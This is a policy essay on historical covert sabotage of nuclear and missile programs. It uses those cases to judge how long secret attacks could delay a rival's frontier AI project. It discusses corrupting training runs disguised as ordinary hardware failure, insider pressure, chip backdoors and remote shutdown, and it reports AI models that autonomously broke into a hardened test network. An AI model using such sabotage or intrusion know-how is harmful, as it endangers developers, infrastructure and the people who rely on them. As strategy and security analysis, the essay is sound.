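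The United States may have had more success against North Korean missiles, though this is disputed. Sanger and his colleague William Broad reported in the *New York Times* in 2017 that in 2014 Barack Obama had ordered more cyber and electronic attacks on the missile program, hoping to spoil test launches in their first seconds. Several launches then failed. The Musudan, an intermediate-range missile, had the worst record, failing in seven of its eight tests in 2016.

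Sanger and Broad acknowledged that bad manufacturing and incompetence can also make missiles fail. Jeffrey Lewis, an expert on North Korean weapons, doubted that sabotage was responsible, since new missiles often fail and other North Korean models were flying well. The Musudan's record alone can't settle whether sabotage caused its failures. If a new missile that hadn't been sabotaged had a 50% chance of failing on each launch, it would fail at least seven times in eight launches only about 4% of the time. If it had a 70% chance of failing, that would happen about a quarter of the time. A 70% failure rate may be too pessimistic even for a rushed design, but nobody outside the program knows the right figure.

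Whatever caused the failures, they did not stop the program for long. By 2017 North Korea had moved from the Musudan to designs with a different engine, and that year it successfully tested new missiles, including one with enough range to reach the mainland United States. If sabotage ruined the earlier tests, it may have pushed North Korea towards a better missile sooner.

### Sabotaged calculations

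An older piece of malware called fast16 is a closer parallel to sabotaging an AI training run than Stuxnet is, because it gave engineers wrong answers rather than damaging machines. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Uncover Pre-Stuxnet fast16* (2026), the security company SentinelOne traced it to 2005 and found that it altered the results of high-precision calculations. It spread between computers so that a whole facility would get the same wrong results, and an engineer who repeated a calculation on another machine would not notice the error.

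SentinelOne did not know exactly which calculations the attackers wanted to corrupt. A month later, Symantec's *Fast16* (2026) identified them from an analysis of the code. Fast16 targeted two commercial engineering programs that companies use to simulate car crashes and explosions, among other things, but it interfered only when someone was simulating a detonation of the kind used in a nuclear weapon. It then falsified values such as the pressure inside the uranium.

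David Albright, who had studied the damage at Natanz, told Zero Day that fast16's target was probably Iran, but he could not rule out North Korea or Syria. The name fast16 had appeared in files stolen from the US National Security Agency, which suggests that the agency or an ally made it. Zero Day argues that fast16 and Stuxnet were part of the same campaign, because the attackers were already preparing Stuxnet in 2005.

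Nobody has shown how long fast16 delayed its victims. Albright thinks a reduction of 1–5% in the results would have looked normal, and that engineers would have wasted time and lost confidence trying to repair a design that might have been sound. Symantec is less sure they would have been fooled, since changing one value can make it inconsistent with others in ways an expert would notice. It is also unclear whether fast16 lowered or raised the results. Zero Day says the engineers would have believed their simulated bombs were failing, but one of Symantec's tests showed the uranium compressing more than it should have.

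The attackers prepared fast16 for up to ten versions of the software, and added support for one older version after a newer one. Symantec suggests that the victims' engineers may have seen strange results, blamed the new software and gone back to the old version, which the attackers then corrupted too. If so, fast16 wasted some of the engineers' time, and the attackers needed steady intelligence about which software their victims were using.

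The delay is especially hard to estimate because Iran may not have been working very hard on a bomb by then. American intelligence agencies later judged that Iran had stopped its weapons work in 2003, two years before the attackers finished the surviving copy of fast16. Israeli and German agencies believed that the work resumed in 2005. Albright thinks the work continued on a much smaller scale, with computer simulations but no physical tests. If he is right, the engineers relied heavily on the results that fast16 corrupted and could not check them against experiments.

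SentinelOne's report, quoted in Paganini's *Fast16*, calls the attack "a harbinger" of sabotage against "ultra expensive high-precision computing workloads". Training a leading AI model is expensive, but it usually relies on low-precision arithmetic and can tolerate many small errors. Developers can also test a model during training on problems with known answers, a check that Iran's bomb designers seem to have lacked.

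## What killing scientists and intercepting supplies achieved

Stuxnet attacked a program's machines. States have also attacked the people who design the machines and the supplies that go into them.

In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, the political scientists Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark report nearly 100 attacks on scientists between 1944 and 2025. They count any case in which a state captured, threatened, injured or killed a scientist to keep an adversary from getting weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries attacked scientists from nine nuclear programs. The United States and Israel allegedly carried out the most attacks, and since 1950 the most frequent targets have worked for Egypt, Iraq and Iran.

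Jordan and Whitlark conclude that such attacks may delay a program but are unlikely to destroy it, and could make a government want the weapon more. Counting attacks can't show how long the delays were, because nobody knows how fast the programs would have moved without them. Individual cases are better evidence of when the method works.

### Egypt and Iraq

Israel's campaign against Egypt's missile program in the 1960s looks like the greatest success. Egypt had hired German engineers, some of whom had worked on Hitler's rocket program. In 1962 the Mossad killed Heinz Krug, whose company bought supplies for the project, and it tried to kill an electronics expert. Yitzhak Shamir, later Israel's prime minister, ran the hit squad, according to an Israeli newspaper story summarized in the Los Angeles Times' *Shamir Ran Mossad Hit Squad, Paper Says*.

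Swiss police arrested two Mossad agents for threatening an engineer's daughter, and the scandal endangered Israel's improving relations with West Germany. Prime Minister David Ben-Gurion halted the campaign, and the Mossad's director resigned. His successor thought he had exaggerated the danger from the missiles.

But most of the Germans did leave Egypt. Jewish Virtual Library's *Operation Damocles* cites the journalist Ronen Bergman's account that West Germany offered them jobs at home and nearly all accepted, "perhaps in fear for their lives". The threats and job offers worked together, so it is hard to say how much either would have achieved alone. Egypt was also unusually vulnerable because it depended on foreigners who could go home. Historians have only partly researched the Germans' role, according to Riegler (2014) in *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“*.

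The killings linked to Iraq achieved less. In June 1980 somebody beat Yahia El-Meshad, an Egyptian who led Iraq's nuclear program, to death in a Paris hotel room. The Mossad allegedly bombed the home and firm of an Italian engineer that year as a warning to other Europeans. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor a year later, so it evidently didn't think the attacks on individuals had been enough.

Gerald Bull, a Canadian artillery designer, may have been harder to replace. He was building an enormous gun for Iraq when someone shot him outside his Brussels apartment in 1990. The project collapsed, but British customs officers seized parts of the gun within weeks, so his death was not the only cause.

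### The killings in Iran

In 2010 bombs in Tehran killed the physicist Masoud Alimohammadi and the nuclear engineer Majid Shahriari. Another bomb wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, who later ran Iran's atomic energy agency. Gunmen killed Darioush Rezaeinejad in 2011, and a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, an official at Natanz, in January 2012. No government admitted responsibility.

Even the number of deaths is uncertain. Jordan and Whitlark count ten scientists killed between 2007 and the war of June 2025, while the Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* counts six. It is unclear whether some of the deaths were killings. One physicist, for example, died of gas poisoning in 2007, which may have been an accident.

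The continued growth of Iran's enriched uranium production through these years is a poor measure of the killings' effect. Alimohammadi and Shahriari had been leaders of the Amad Plan, Iran's secret effort to design a bomb, so their deaths could have slowed weapons research without affecting the centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security thinks the early killings were disruptive in the short term but manageable in the long term. Maher (2012), in *The Covert War against Iran's Nuclear Program*, called covert action as a whole increasingly ineffective and bad for diplomacy.

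In November 2020 a remotely operated machine gun killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led the Amad Plan. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Four ways the killing of Iran's nuclear scientist will undercut US national security* (2020) quotes Bruce Riedel, a former CIA officer, dismissing the idea that this was a devastating blow: "No individual is crucial in a nuclear program like this anymore." Perkovich (2020), in *Why Was Iran's Top Nuclear Scientist Assassinated?*, thought the main purpose was to cause trouble between Tehran and the incoming Biden administration. If he was right, the attackers wouldn't have judged their success by how much time Iran lost. Iran's parliament responded to the killing with a law expanding enrichment.

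The attacks of June 2025 were much larger, and this time Israel immediately claimed responsibility. According to early reports, they killed at least 14 scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security later identified 19 dead, of whom Israel had named 11 as senior nuclear scientists. Nine of the 11 had worked on the Amad Plan, and several shared specialties, such as explosives. The institute found no evidence linking the other eight to the weapons program, though little public information exists about them. One was a scientist's wife, and another was an AI expert who may have died because of an explosion next door.

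The killings continued when Israel and the United States went to war with Iran again in February 2026. Salem and Shalev report in *Before winding down the war* that Israel was by then targeting university departments and low-level figures as well as leaders. They quote an Israeli security source who said the targets included "the ranks that could replace them". Even so, the political scientist Nicole Grajewski estimated that Iran could build a simple bomb within one to two years if the war stopped.

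That estimate, like most later assessments, covers the effects of bombing as well as assassination. In *The threat from Isfahan* (Cohen, 2026), the Israeli nuclear expert Ephraim Asculai said that the strikes had significantly delayed the program but Iran still had the means to rebuild it. Former Israeli officials likewise said that Iran had kept the necessary expertise, according to Ynet's *There's no single component that, if destroyed, would make Iran's nuclear program disappear* (2026). Nobody has published a convincing estimate of what the killings alone achieved.

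### When losing a person slows a program

Killing a scientist causes the most delay when few others can do the same work and nobody has written down how to do it. Some of what the scientist knows is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the job and can't fully pass it on in instructions. Agahi (2026), in *You can destroy a facility. What about knowledge?*, points out that killing the expert doesn't erase what colleagues and students have already learned.

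Suppose a hypothetical program has 200 specialists and needs 30 particular skills, and an attack kills 14 of them at random. If only one person has each skill, the program will lose about two skills. If two people have each skill, the chance of losing any is only about 13%. An attacker who knows who has each skill will do better, but needs spies deep inside the program.

Even well-informed outsiders misjudge which scientists matter to a weapons program. During the Second World War, American intelligence sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player, to a lecture by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg in Zurich, with a pistol and orders to shoot him if Germany seemed close to a bomb. Berg heard nothing to suggest that it was and let him live. William Tobey, a former White House official, notes in *Overview* (2020) that Manhattan Project scientists tended to overestimate Heisenberg's role, even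 though several had studied with or under him. Tobey adds that an attacker has to predict which skills a program will need next. In a mature program, the engineers and technicians may be harder to replace than the famous physicists.

Iran had prepared for the loss of its experts. When it scaled back the Amad Plan in 2003, Alimohammadi told his colleagues to document all their scientific work and keep their best staff. Many of the program's leaders also taught at universities, where they trained possible successors. According to Al Majalla's *Can Israel kill Iran's nuclear know-how?*, Abbasi-Davani said in April 2025, two months before Israel killed him, that Iran had distributed its nuclear knowledge across education and research.

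The Institute for Science and International Security still thinks the 2025 killings may have done lasting damage. Because Iran was so afraid of leaks, perhaps only a few people knew how all the parts of its weapons work fitted together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the program's archive and warned other scientists on social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons. The Irregular Warfare Initiative's *We'll Go No More Enriching* similarly argues that knowledge of general physics survives such a campaign better than knowledge of one particular program. This is plausible for the next few years. But the 11 scientists on Israel's list averaged 60 years old, so Iran would soon have had to replace many of them anyway.

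The fear that killings create may matter more than the deaths if it keeps young scientists out of weapons work, though outsiders can't count the people who chose another career because of it. Fear also makes a program more secretive. Tobey warns that a government can cite the killings as a reason to withhold its scientists' names from international inspectors, who then lose an important way to find out what it is doing.

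Agahi favors offering scientists other work. After the Soviet Union collapsed, Western governments worried that unemployed weapons experts might sell their skills, and a center founded in 1992 helped these experts find peaceful work. The method suits programs whose staff are free to leave. The Germans in Egypt fit that description much better than the officers who ran Iran's weapons research.

### Objections to killing researchers

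In peacetime, human rights law forbids states from killing people arbitrarily, so the secret killings of scientists from 2010 to 2012 are hard to defend unless Iran and its attacker were already at war. Even then, civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in the fighting.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) proposed three tests in 2009 for whether a civilian is directly participating in hostilities. The civilian's act must be likely to harm the enemy's military or people protected from attack, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to help one side against the other. The ICRC says harm is direct only if it follows from the act in a single step, which normally excludes scientific research. On this basis, Völkerrechtsblog's *Beyond the Reactor* treats scientists as only indirect participants.

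Michael Schmitt, a legal scholar who attended the ICRC's expert meetings, disagrees in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). He would ask how essential the person's work is to using force against the enemy. Some experts at the meetings also doubted that the usual protection should cover people whose knowledge might decide a war, such as nuclear scientists in the 1940s. Schmitt leans towards thinking Israel's attacks in June 2025 were lawful, but says he lacks the facts to be sure. A more confident defense, published in *JUSTICE*, the journal of an association of Jewish lawyers, is that the scientists were using exceptional expertise to arm Iran with nuclear weapons for use against Israel.

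People disagree about the morality of these attacks in much the same way. Hecker and Milani, in *Stop killing Iranian nuclear scientists*, call threats against scientists morally indefensible whoever makes them. The philosopher Tamar Meisels argues in *Assassination* (2014) that people who make weapons may sometimes be morally liable to attack, as some munitions workers may be. At most, her argument justifies harming the scientists themselves, but the 2025 attacks also killed many of their relatives. PBS's *Strike on Iran* shows an apartment block where many academics lived.

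Tobey (2012), in *Nuclear scientists as assassination targets*, expects a government that fears for its survival to override objections to killing scientists. He adds that the world would be more dangerous if every country felt entitled to kill foreigners who improved their own country's military.

Such killings are much harder to defend when the targets are AI researchers. Schmitt says the research has to be meant to produce or use the weapon, and that being useful to a weapons program isn't enough. Most leading AI researchers work for companies that sell products to the public, and their countries are not at war with each other.

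### The *BBC China* and Libya

Intercepting supplies usually harms nobody, and its best-known case ended with a country giving up its weapons. In 2003 American and British spies learned that the nuclear trafficker A. Q. Khan's network was shipping centrifuge parts to Libya. On October 3, with German and Italian help, they had the German-owned ship *BBC China* brought to the Italian port of Taranto. Officials there removed five containers holding thousands of centrifuge parts, which the ship's papers listed as used machine parts. On December 19 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programs.

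This process began before the seizure. *Cooperation in the Libya WMD Disarmament Case* (Tobey, 2017), based on interviews with nine former officials, shows that Libya had approached Britain in March but then spent the summer resisting inspection. Four days after the seizure, a British intelligence officer confronted the Libyans with evidence of their centrifuge program, and they agreed to admit a technical team that month. When a second team arrived in December, the Libyans acknowledged that they had a nuclear weapons program and had bought weapon designs from Khan.

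The evidence therefore seems to have mattered more than the missing parts, because it made further denial pointless. A senior American intelligence official, quoted by the Arms Control Association, also said that the seizure had not prompted Libya's decision. Muammar Gaddafi wanted to end his country's isolation and attract foreign investment in its oil industry. One negotiator also sensed that Saddam Hussein's capture that December weighed heavily on the Libyans.

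The spies also missed a shipment. International inspectors found that more centrifuge parts had reached Libya in March 2004, Business Recorder reported. Libya disclosed the parts when it could have hidden them, which suggests that it had really decided to stop.

Seizing parts works best against a country that has to buy complete centrifuges, so Khan's earlier customers were harder to stop. According to RUSI's *AQ Khan Redux?*, Iran received drawings and sample centrifuges from his network in the late 1980s and has since developed at least ten models of its own.

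Intercepting a shipment also sacrifices intelligence. George Tenet, who then ran the CIA, described having to choose between stopping a suspicious shipment at once and watching it to find the rest of the network. The agency followed Khan for years before it intercepted the *BBC China*, and he kept selling nuclear technology during that time.

### Tampering and export controls

Open interdiction means seizing a shipment, so the buyer soon learns that the goods are gone. Secret tampering means altering the goods so that they arrive but don't work properly. Export controls are laws that forbid companies to sell the goods without permission.

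| Method | What the buyer knows | What the other side needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open interdiction | The shipment is missing | Intelligence about a shipment and authority to stop it | Other shipments may get through |
| Secret tampering | Nothing, at first | Access to a supplier or carrier | The buyer may find the fault and keep the equipment |
| Export control | It can't buy openly | Cooperation from the countries that make the goods | Smuggling and home-made substitutes |

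Western agencies apparently tampered with equipment bound for Iran and Libya. *A Note on Eli Lake's New Report*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, refers to modified vacuum pumps that reached both countries. A German company had sold seven such pumps to national laboratories in 2000, and one ended up at Natanz through a trading company in Dubai. It is unclear who passed them on. According to the Indian newspaper The Tribune, former CIA officer James Lawler has since said the agency sabotaged centrifuge programs using methods developed with national laboratories.

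The head of Iran's atomic agency said in 2007 that someone had manipulated imported power supplies, and that about 50 centrifuges had exploded as a result. That is far fewer than the thousand or so that broke in 2009 and 2010. Tampering can also waste time, because engineers who find one bad part have to check the others.

Export controls may have held Iran back more than either seizure or tampering. *Iran's Nuclear Setbacks*, written by Albright and Stricker in early 2011, estimated that shortages of special steel and other materials would limit Iran to between 12,000 and 15,000 of its basic centrifuges. Iran had already installed about 9,000 and broken another 2,000. Under that limit, every centrifuge Stuxnet destroyed would have been a lasting loss, and a thousand would have been about 7–8% of all Iran could ever build. But Iran had installed about 18,000 by the time of the 2015 nuclear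 deal, so it evidently found more materials.

Export controls also drove Iran to buy from smugglers, whose networks foreign agencies infiltrated. A government that can't buy from the manufacturer has to rely on middlemen, some of whom may work for its enemies.

Israel exploited this kind of trust in September 2024, when thousands of pagers used by the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah exploded at about the same time. Radios exploded the next day. The two attacks killed dozens of people, including children, and wounded thousands. Former Mossad officers later said on American television that Israel had sold Hezbollah the devices through front companies. The group had been carrying the rigged radios for about ten years.

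The attack targeted people, not a weapons program, and UN human rights experts called it a violation of international law. It proved that an intelligence service can secretly control a supply chain for years. It also gave every government a reason to inspect what it buys, so the same method would probably be harder to use again.

### AI chips

The supply of advanced AI chips is easier to control than that of centrifuge parts. Khan's network had factories on three continents, and Iran learned to make centrifuges itself. Nvidia designs most of the world's leading AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all of them, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines for printing them. Three friendly governments can therefore restrict most of the supply by law, without covert action.

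The chips are harder to control once they leave the factory. Researchers at CNAS estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. Even 10,000 would be enough for a substantial training run if one developer could collect them all. Chinese companies can also rent chips in other countries, often legally.

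Arrests have stopped only a small part of this trade. In December 2025 American prosecutors announced that they had broken up a network that exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. At $30,000 each, that is about 5,000 chips, or less than 4% of the middle CNAS estimate for one year. Export controls also last only as long as a government thinks they are worth the lost sales. On the day prosecutors announced the case, President Trump said he would let Nvidia sell one of the models involved, the H200, to approved customers in China.

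Reuters reported in August 2025 that American officials had hidden tracking devices in some shipments of servers containing AI chips. The trackers were meant to show where smugglers took the servers and help build cases against them. Smugglers had already learned to look for the devices, and according to court papers, one suspect warned another to check carefully. The officials also faced Tenet's dilemma, since seizing a tracked shipment reveals to the smugglers how they were caught.

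A chip could also report its own location. A server at a known place sends it a message, and the chip returns an answer that only it can sign. Signals in optical fiber travel about 200 kilometers per millisecond, so the round-trip delay limits how far away the chip can be. A chip in Singapore could answer a server there in a few milliseconds. If someone had moved it to Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, the answer would take at least 38 milliseconds.

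American legislators introduced a bill in May 2025 that would require location checks on exported AI chips, and Nvidia later built optional software for such checks. A check can reveal that a chip has moved or stopped responding, but someone still has to act on that information.

Chinese officials suspect that such features could do more than report a location. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged back doors in the H20, a weaker chip made for the Chinese market. Nvidia denied that its chips had back doors or remote off-switches, and argued that building them in would help hackers. Nobody has published evidence of a back door in the H20, but the authorities discouraged Chinese companies from buying it. Suspicion alone thus reduced China's supply of foreign chips, at least for a while, and gave Chinese companies another reason to buy from domestic chipmakers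 such as Huawei, over which the United States has much less control.

Tampering with foreign chips, or just talking about it, encourages a country to do without them. This is a serious drawback for anyone hoping to combine tampering with export controls, which are most powerful while the country still wants those chips. It would also make the remote shutdown mechanism in MIRI's draft treaty harder to accept, because governments would have to knowingly install the kind of mechanism they now fear is hidden in their chips.

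### AI knowledge

AI programs are poor targets for the tactics that states used against nuclear scientists. Thousands of people can advance AI research, and many of them have published their methods. They also change employers often and take what they know with them. Centrifuge and bomb designers usually work in secret for one government, so their knowledge reaches far fewer people.

AI knowledge is also easier to copy. A country that gets centrifuge drawings still has to find the right steel and learn to make rotors that don't break. Someone who copies a model's weights needs only suitable chips to run them, and companies have released many capable models for anyone to download.

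The leading AI companies now keep their best methods secret, and very large training runs take practical experience that papers don't teach. Companies also think some individuals matter a great deal. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered a few researchers more than $100 million each to join. OpenAI lost several people to Meta that summer and still released its GPT-5 model in August, though most of the work was presumably finished before they left.

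Most AI researchers can still change jobs, so a government could weaken a rival's project peacefully by offering its researchers visas, money and interesting work, much as West Germany did for the engineers in Egypt.

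## Whether an AI project can be set back covertly, and for how long

MAIM depends on AI projects being easier to disrupt than to protect. A capable state could probably get inside one and damage it. It is much less clear that the damage would last, because a developer can repeat lost computation, whereas Iran had to build new centrifuges.

### Attacks on data centers so far

The best-documented attack on data centers was carried out openly. On March 1, 2026, Iranian drones damaged three Amazon data centers in the Middle East, in response to the American military campaign against Iran. According to Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), Amazon confirmed structural damage and power interruptions, and water from the fire suppression systems caused further damage. Iranian state media said the Revolutionary Guards had targeted the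 site in Bahrain because it supported American military and intelligence operations. Iran was apparently not trying to slow AI research. The strikes are good evidence that data centers are vulnerable to attack, but not that attacking them would delay an AI project by much.

Public evidence of covert attacks is thin and mostly secondhand. Edouard and Jeremie Harris of Gladstone AI, which advises the US government, spent a year researching *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Security officials and data center operators told them about two attacks, according to TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says*. In one, intruders stole intellectual property from a leading American company's AI data center. The other targeted a single component at a similar site and failed, but success would have shut down the entire site for months. The Harrises did not identify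 the component, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

Most AI companies have had no duty to report security breaches. After a serious one in 2023, OpenAI decided the intruder was acting alone and did not tell the authorities. Erich Grunewald and Asher Brass Gershovich describe this case in IAPS's *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, which draws on input from 21 security experts. They conclude that AI data centers are not on track to withstand advanced state attackers. Chinese state hackers have stayed inside critical American networks for months or even years before anyone noticed, and foreign hackers often get into high-security government systems too.

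Grunewald and Brass Gershovich found no security standard written for AI data centers. NIST, the American standards agency, has since made a start with *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (2026), a first draft that looks for gaps in protection and makes basic recommendations. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) explains that these sites need special treatment because they concentrate so much value that their owners have to expect foreign states and skilled insiders to target them.

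No company or government has publicly confirmed the secret sabotage of a leading training run. Perhaps nobody has tried it, or a developer mistook a successful attack for a bug. Estimates of how long such an attack would delay a project therefore have to rely on models and analogies.

### Where an AI project is weak

Training data and model weights are the most valuable things in an AI facility, and damage to them may go unnoticed. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich point out that weights are easier to protect from theft than ideas are, because nobody can memorize a file that large and it is hard to move one out undetected. The size of the file is less help against sabotage, because a saboteur can damage a model without removing it.

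AI hardware often fails without sabotage. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models reports 419 unexpected interruptions over 54 days of training on up to 16,384 chips, about one every three hours, and traces most of them to hardware. Malik (2026), in *AI's Volatile Power Demand Is Damaging Its Own Data Centers*, describes how rapid swings in the chips' demand for electricity wear out batteries, generators and cooling systems. A saboteur could disguise damage as one of these ordinary failures. But frequent failures have also forced developers to build systems that survive them, and Meta's chips still did useful work more than 90% of the time.

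Power and cooling equipment is harder to replace than a single chip. A frontier data center holds tens of thousands of processors in one building and, according to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, draws hundreds of megawatts at a fixed and known address. Brookings notes that losing key cooling equipment, transformers or generators can take a large cluster offline. Some of this equipment is already scarce because so many companies are building at once, so damage to it could last much longer than damage to a training run.

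The Harrises consider insiders a big problem. Like Hendrycks, they point to the many Chinese nationals at American labs, and add that the Chinese government is known to use people's family and financial ties as leverage. This shows that pressure is possible, but not how often it works. Lawfare suggests that regulators set minimum standards for screening staff, controlling who enters a data center, and checking the hardware that goes in. American regulators could not impose these rules abroad, where companies often share a building with tenants they don't know.

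The United States and China can each get into the other's AI projects through the supply chain. Chinese developers want American chips, and American data centers contain Chinese-made components that the Harrises fear could hide back doors. Grunewald and Brass Gershovich recommend that Western governments identify which components come from China and buy them elsewhere.

### Recovering from a corrupted training run

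A developer that finds a corrupted run can go back to an earlier saved copy, as Abecassis expects.

Suppose a training run should take 100 days, but a saboteur corrupts it on day 40 and the developer notices on day 70. If the developer can tell when the corruption started and has a sound copy of the model from day 40, it has to repeat 30 days of work. If the chips also stand idle for ten days while engineers look for the cause, the total delay is 40 days.

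| What the developer notices | Work to repeat | Idle time | Run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| The corruption, on day 41 | 1 day | 10 days | Day 111 |
| The corruption, on day 70 | 30 days | 10 days | Day 140 |
| The corruption, on day 70, but not when it began | 70 days | 10 days | Day 180 |
| The corruption, on day 100 | 60 days | 10 days | Day 170 |
| Nothing | None | None | Day 100, with a worse model |

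The delay depends mostly on how quickly the developer notices the corruption and whether it can find a copy it trusts. Better testing during training helps with both, and the developer can repeat the lost work faster if it has more chips by then. A second attack of the same kind would probably delay it less, since its engineers would know what to look for.

Unlike data, a wrecked power transformer can't be restored from a saved copy, so the developer has to buy another or move the work to a different site. Brookings says training depends much less on location than answering users' questions does, so a company with several large data centers may be able to move a training run, while a company with only one would have to wait for repairs.

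The loss of trust could set a developer back more than the lost computation. A developer that finds one corrupted run has to check what else the intruder touched, including data and code shared with its other models. If an affected model helped write software for its successor, engineers have to check that software too. Delaney suggests that a state might merely claim to have planted a back door, which would exploit the same doubt.

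A developer in a hurry may use the suspect model anyway. That would shorten the delay but put a system that nobody fully trusts to work on research or defense. A corrupted model could be more dangerous than the one its developer meant to build, which should worry anyone who supports sabotage because they fear losing control of AI.

### What a lost month is worth

Delaying a training run by a month delays superintelligence by less than a month. On November 30, 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay its next model's pretraining, the long first stage of a training run, by six weeks. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effect using a model of how AI might speed up AI research, from Lifland's forecasting group, the AI Futures Project. In that model, the six-week delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to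 three days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher.

The main reason is that Anthropic's staff and AI systems can keep developing better methods in the meantime with the models they already have, and the next training run will benefit from what they learn. Two to three days is about 5–7% of six weeks. At that rate, the 40-day delay in the example would also postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

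Sabotage would probably set a project back more than a planned pause of the same length. In a planned pause, the chips can do other work and the staff can continue their research, while sabotage wastes computation and leaves engineers searching for the fault. The forecast is also very uncertain, since nobody has seen AI research become fully automated. But even if the effect were ten times larger, a successful attack on one training run would delay the project by only about three or four weeks.

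Delaying the use of every new model has a much larger effect. Amodei has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model to help build the next one. Lifland estimates that this rule would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same forecasting model and finds that a 60-day wait would postpone superintelligence by about four months, and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The delays are limited because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

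These estimates concern voluntary rules, but they suggest why creating distrust might be the saboteur's most effective method. If a developer became so suspicious that it spent 60 days checking every new model before letting it do research, the effect would resemble a 60-day waiting period, and the saboteur would gain around four months instead of a few days. But the saboteur would have to keep the developer worried for the whole race, and a government that feared losing would press the developer to check less.

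### What open strikes would achieve

A model of open attacks on AI hardware gives a rough upper limit for what secret attacks on hardware could do. It estimates how long the United States or China could delay the other's progress towards superintelligence by destroying chips and chip factories.

The model starts with the "effective compute" needed to reach a given level of AI. Effective compute combines the number and speed of a country's chips with the efficiency of its methods. If researchers find a way to train the same AI system with half as many operations, effective compute doubles without any new chips. The model forecasts how much computing hardware each country will have and how quickly its methods will improve, which depends partly on how much hardware its researchers can use. It assumes that tighter controls will reduce China's access to foreign chips, so China's share of the world's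 AI compute falls from 14% to about 9% by the time of the attack. The model then removes some of the hardware and calculates how much later each country reaches the target.

| Attack | Effect in the model |
|---|---|
| Destroy 50–90% of a country's existing compute | Little delay, because new chips soon replace the losses |
| Destroy the leading chip factories | Nearly ten times the peak delay, but only if the attack comes early |
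| Do both | A long delay that lasts better when the attack comes late |
| Do both, then keep destroying 90% of new compute each month | The longest delay |

Even extensive attacks delay superintelligence by roughly one to five years. No attack in the model delays it by more than three years if carried out in the final year before superintelligence.

Destroying existing chips achieves little if new ones keep arriving. Suppose a hypothetical country has 100 units of compute and will add 150 at a steady rate over the next year. If an attack destroys 90 units, the country is back to 100 in about seven months. If it then adds 375 units in the second year, it ends that year with 535 units instead of 625, only about three months behind schedule.

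The attacked country can also pool its surviving compute. In the model, the government gives nine-tenths of it to the leading developer, which stops serving customers and uses all of it for research. This nearly cancels the delay from attacking both data centers and factories. Suppose the leading developer had 25 of the country's 100 units of compute before an attack that destroyed 60. The government could then leave it with 36 of the remaining 40, more than it had at the start. The author warns that a lighter attack, such as one on chip supply alone, could therefore speed up the project it was meant to slow.

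These results assume that the victim is determined to keep racing and pays to rebuild. Private investors might refuse to finance data centers that a foreign power had started bombing, although a frightened government could pay for them instead. The three-year limit also depends on AI rapidly improving its own methods. If progress depended more on hardware, destroying hardware would delay the project longer.

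An attack on chip production delays the rival most if it happens early, but that is when there is the least evidence that superintelligence is coming. By the time the danger is obvious, the rival may already have installed the chips it needs.

### What this implies for secret attacks

An open campaign against dozens of sites delays a program by a few years, and a secret one would have to be much smaller. Stuxnet appears to have broken 11–12% of the centrifuges at Natanz. If malware broke the same share of the example country's chips, new deliveries would replace them in about four weeks.

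Spending on data centers makes this kind of attrition look even less promising. The Carnegie Endowment estimates that the biggest American technology companies will spend some $670 billion on compute in a single year, or about $1.8 billion a day. Even an extraordinary covert operation that destroyed $5 billion worth of equipment would destroy the equivalent of less than three days of spending. Replacing the equipment could take longer than that comparison suggests when factories have already sold their output of transformers and chips. The loss would still be small for the industry, though it might be serious for a single company.

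Secret attacks can also do things the hardware model leaves out, such as interfering with data, stealing methods that help the attacker catch up, or making a developer doubt its own results. The model's author thinks it possible that cyberattacks alone could keep states from using AI to automate research, but says nobody knows how well they would work. Many would work only once, since an attack reveals the flaw it used and the defender can fix it.

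On this evidence, a secret attack on one training run would probably delay a developer by days or weeks, and a campaign that kept the developer suspicious might delay it by months. Nothing suggests a delay of years. A few weeks could still matter to a rival that was only a few weeks behind, or to governments close to an agreement, but would do little for anyone hoping to delay superintelligence until researchers learned to control it. A few weeks is also well short of the six months that Delaney's argument requires, so his 60% chance that a frightened China would attack and cause such a delay looks high if China used only covert means.

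### Attack and defense as AI improves

AI is making it much easier to break into computer networks. On December 1, 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported tests of two OpenAI models on Zero Energy, a simulated company network that took five months to design, build and secure. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in, unlike an easier network that no model had completed until April.

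*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra and its predecessor broke into Zero Energy in every run they finished. Astra took a median of 15.4 hours and cost $168 a run, less than half its predecessor's time and cost. Its fastest run took a little over five hours and cost about $50. Both models formed hypotheses, ran experiments and built or repaired their own tools. OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

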